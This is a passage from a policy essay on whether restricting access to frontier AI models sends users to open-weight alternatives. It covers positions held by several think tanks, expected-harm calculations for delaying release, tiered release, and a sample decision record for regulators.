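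R Street Institute says users are "merely redirected" when the United States makes its models harder to get. It cites interest in GLM-5.2 but doesn't measure how many GLM-5.2 users came from a restricted model. In Hua's study, most labelled work by early Fable 5 users went to another closed Anthropic model during the suspension. R Street may still be right about developers in other countries, or about people who lose every leading closed model at once. R Street also notes that Beijing appears to be considering limits on overseas access to China's best models, which would leave users with fewer alternatives.

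Aspen Digital similarly claims that attackers will readily choose open models over closely monitored American ones. It concludes that restriction may become less and less effective, and that the government should give defenders more AI tools and training. The conclusion about defenders doesn't depend on the claim about attackers, because tools that help a hospital fix its systems are valuable whichever model the attacker uses.

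Supporters of tiered release want developers to widen access as evidence of safety accumulates. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations would tie openness to demonstrated safety, and the Centre suggests that in future only verified users might get some models' weights. Thinking Machines would start with a small group of defenders, then offer the public monitored access, and publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. It wants the stages to move quickly enough for defenders' lessons to stay relevant, but it hasn't yet decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage or what should stop it.

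| Position | What it assumes about switching | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The July letter | Restricting open models at home sends developers and users abroad, and defenders gain at least as much from open models as attackers do | Most affected users move to monitored domestic services, or attackers gain more |
| Amodei's reply | A ban on business use would barely touch attackers, and global tests would leave few untested alternatives | Many attacks come through legitimate firms' use of open models, or dangerous untested models stay easy to get |
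| Brookings | Users choose the best model regardless of its origin | Buyers stay with domestic suppliers even when a foreign model is clearly better |
| R Street Institute | Most users who lose a closed model find an equivalent elsewhere | Most of them wait, give up or can't do the same work |
| Aspen Digital | Attackers readily leave monitored services for open models | Attackers keep using closed services even when good open models are available |
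| Tiered release | People will accept limited access for a while instead of using a rival's open model | Most people who are made to wait download another model of equal ability |

Both sides of the dispute have commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports critics' warning that rules on open models could entrench the largest companies. It also says closed developers stand to benefit from more scrutiny of their open competitors. The letter's signatories include chip makers, cloud companies and hosts that earn money when customers run open models. These interests are a good reason to ask both sides for data, but they don't show that either side is wrong.

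### Comparing the two mistakes

A developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights can't take them back, but an authority that wrongly restricts a closed model can lift the restriction, as the US government did after 18 days. This is a strong reason to be more careful about release than about restriction.

However, lifting a restriction doesn't necessarily restore the earlier situation. In the second worked case, 60 of the 100 harmful uses moved to open models and did 120 units of harm, while the other 40 stopped. Suppose the authority notices that harm has risen and lifts the restriction. If the 40 resume on the closed model and the 60 stay on open models, total harm rises to 160 units, compared with 100 before the restriction.

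Evidence from the Fable 5 episode is mixed on whether users return. Traffic recovered on Vercel's gateway but not among the early users in Hua's study. The model also came back with a usage cap and new billing. Aspen Digital reports that organisations now plan for the loss of a frontier model, which may be a more lasting effect. A company that has installed an open model as a backup may keep using it long after the closed one returns.

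Waiting before a release also means losing some of its benefits. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would do 300 units more harm than good, and that if it is safe, a four-month delay for testing would lose 20 units of benefits. Waiting then loses an expected 18 units of benefits (90% of 20) and prevents an expected 30 units of net harm (10% of 300), so it is worthwhile. If the tests would catch only half of all dangerous models, waiting prevents an expected 15 units, and immediate release is slightly better. If the tests are perfect but rivals' open models would cause 60% of the same net harm anyway, waiting prevents an expected 12 units.

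A developer can reduce the downsides of waiting by offering users part of what they want. Thinking Machines, which sells hosted fine-tuning, argues that such a service provides most of the benefits of openness while still letting the provider monitor use and revoke access. A developer can also try to make the eventual release less dangerous by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way resist hostile fine-tuning much better, although a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

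### What a decision-maker should record

AI Frontiers, which opposes most restrictions, would accept a requirement that frontier developers get outside evaluations and document "a considered release decision". Meta already promises to publish its reasons for each deployment decision, broken down by type of risk. Authorities that restrict models should keep similar records. The example below is an invented record for a regulator that limits a closed model's ability to build exploits.

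| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision and the main alternative | Vetted users only from 1 March; the regulator rejected full withdrawal |
| The baselines | The best open model on 1 March, and the best one on 1 January 2026 |
| Estimates of d and r, with reasons | d from 0.2 to 0.5, based on criminal forums; r from 0.8 to 1.5, based on simulated attacks and the provider's records |
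| Expected cost | 5,000 legitimate users wait two weeks for approval |
| Expected value of delay | Software companies deliver fixes for 80% of known serious flaws before open models catch up |
| A forecast that others can check | A 70% chance that fewer than a quarter of rejected applicants use an open model for this work by 1 June |
| What would reverse the decision | New estimates that put d × r above 1, or lost benefits greater than the harm prevented |
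| Review and expiry | Review on 1 June; the restriction ends on 1 September unless the regulator renews it |
| Interests and disagreements | Companies that would gain from the decision, and the reasons of any adviser who opposed it |

A developer can't make published weights expire, so it should record which open models it compared with its own, how it tried to remove the safeguards, and what discovery would lead it to warn defenders. It should also say who it expects to use the model and what they would use otherwise, because its claim about marginal risk depends on both.

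An independent body should hold a dated copy of the record so that nobody can revise the estimates afterwards. It should also arrange to collect the necessary data from the first day, because a regulator that waits until June to ask what rejected applicants did in March will probably reach only some of them. If a regulator's 70% forecasts come true only a third of the time over many decisions, it should stop relying on the method that produced them. A single failed forecast doesn't show that a decision was unreasonable, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten.
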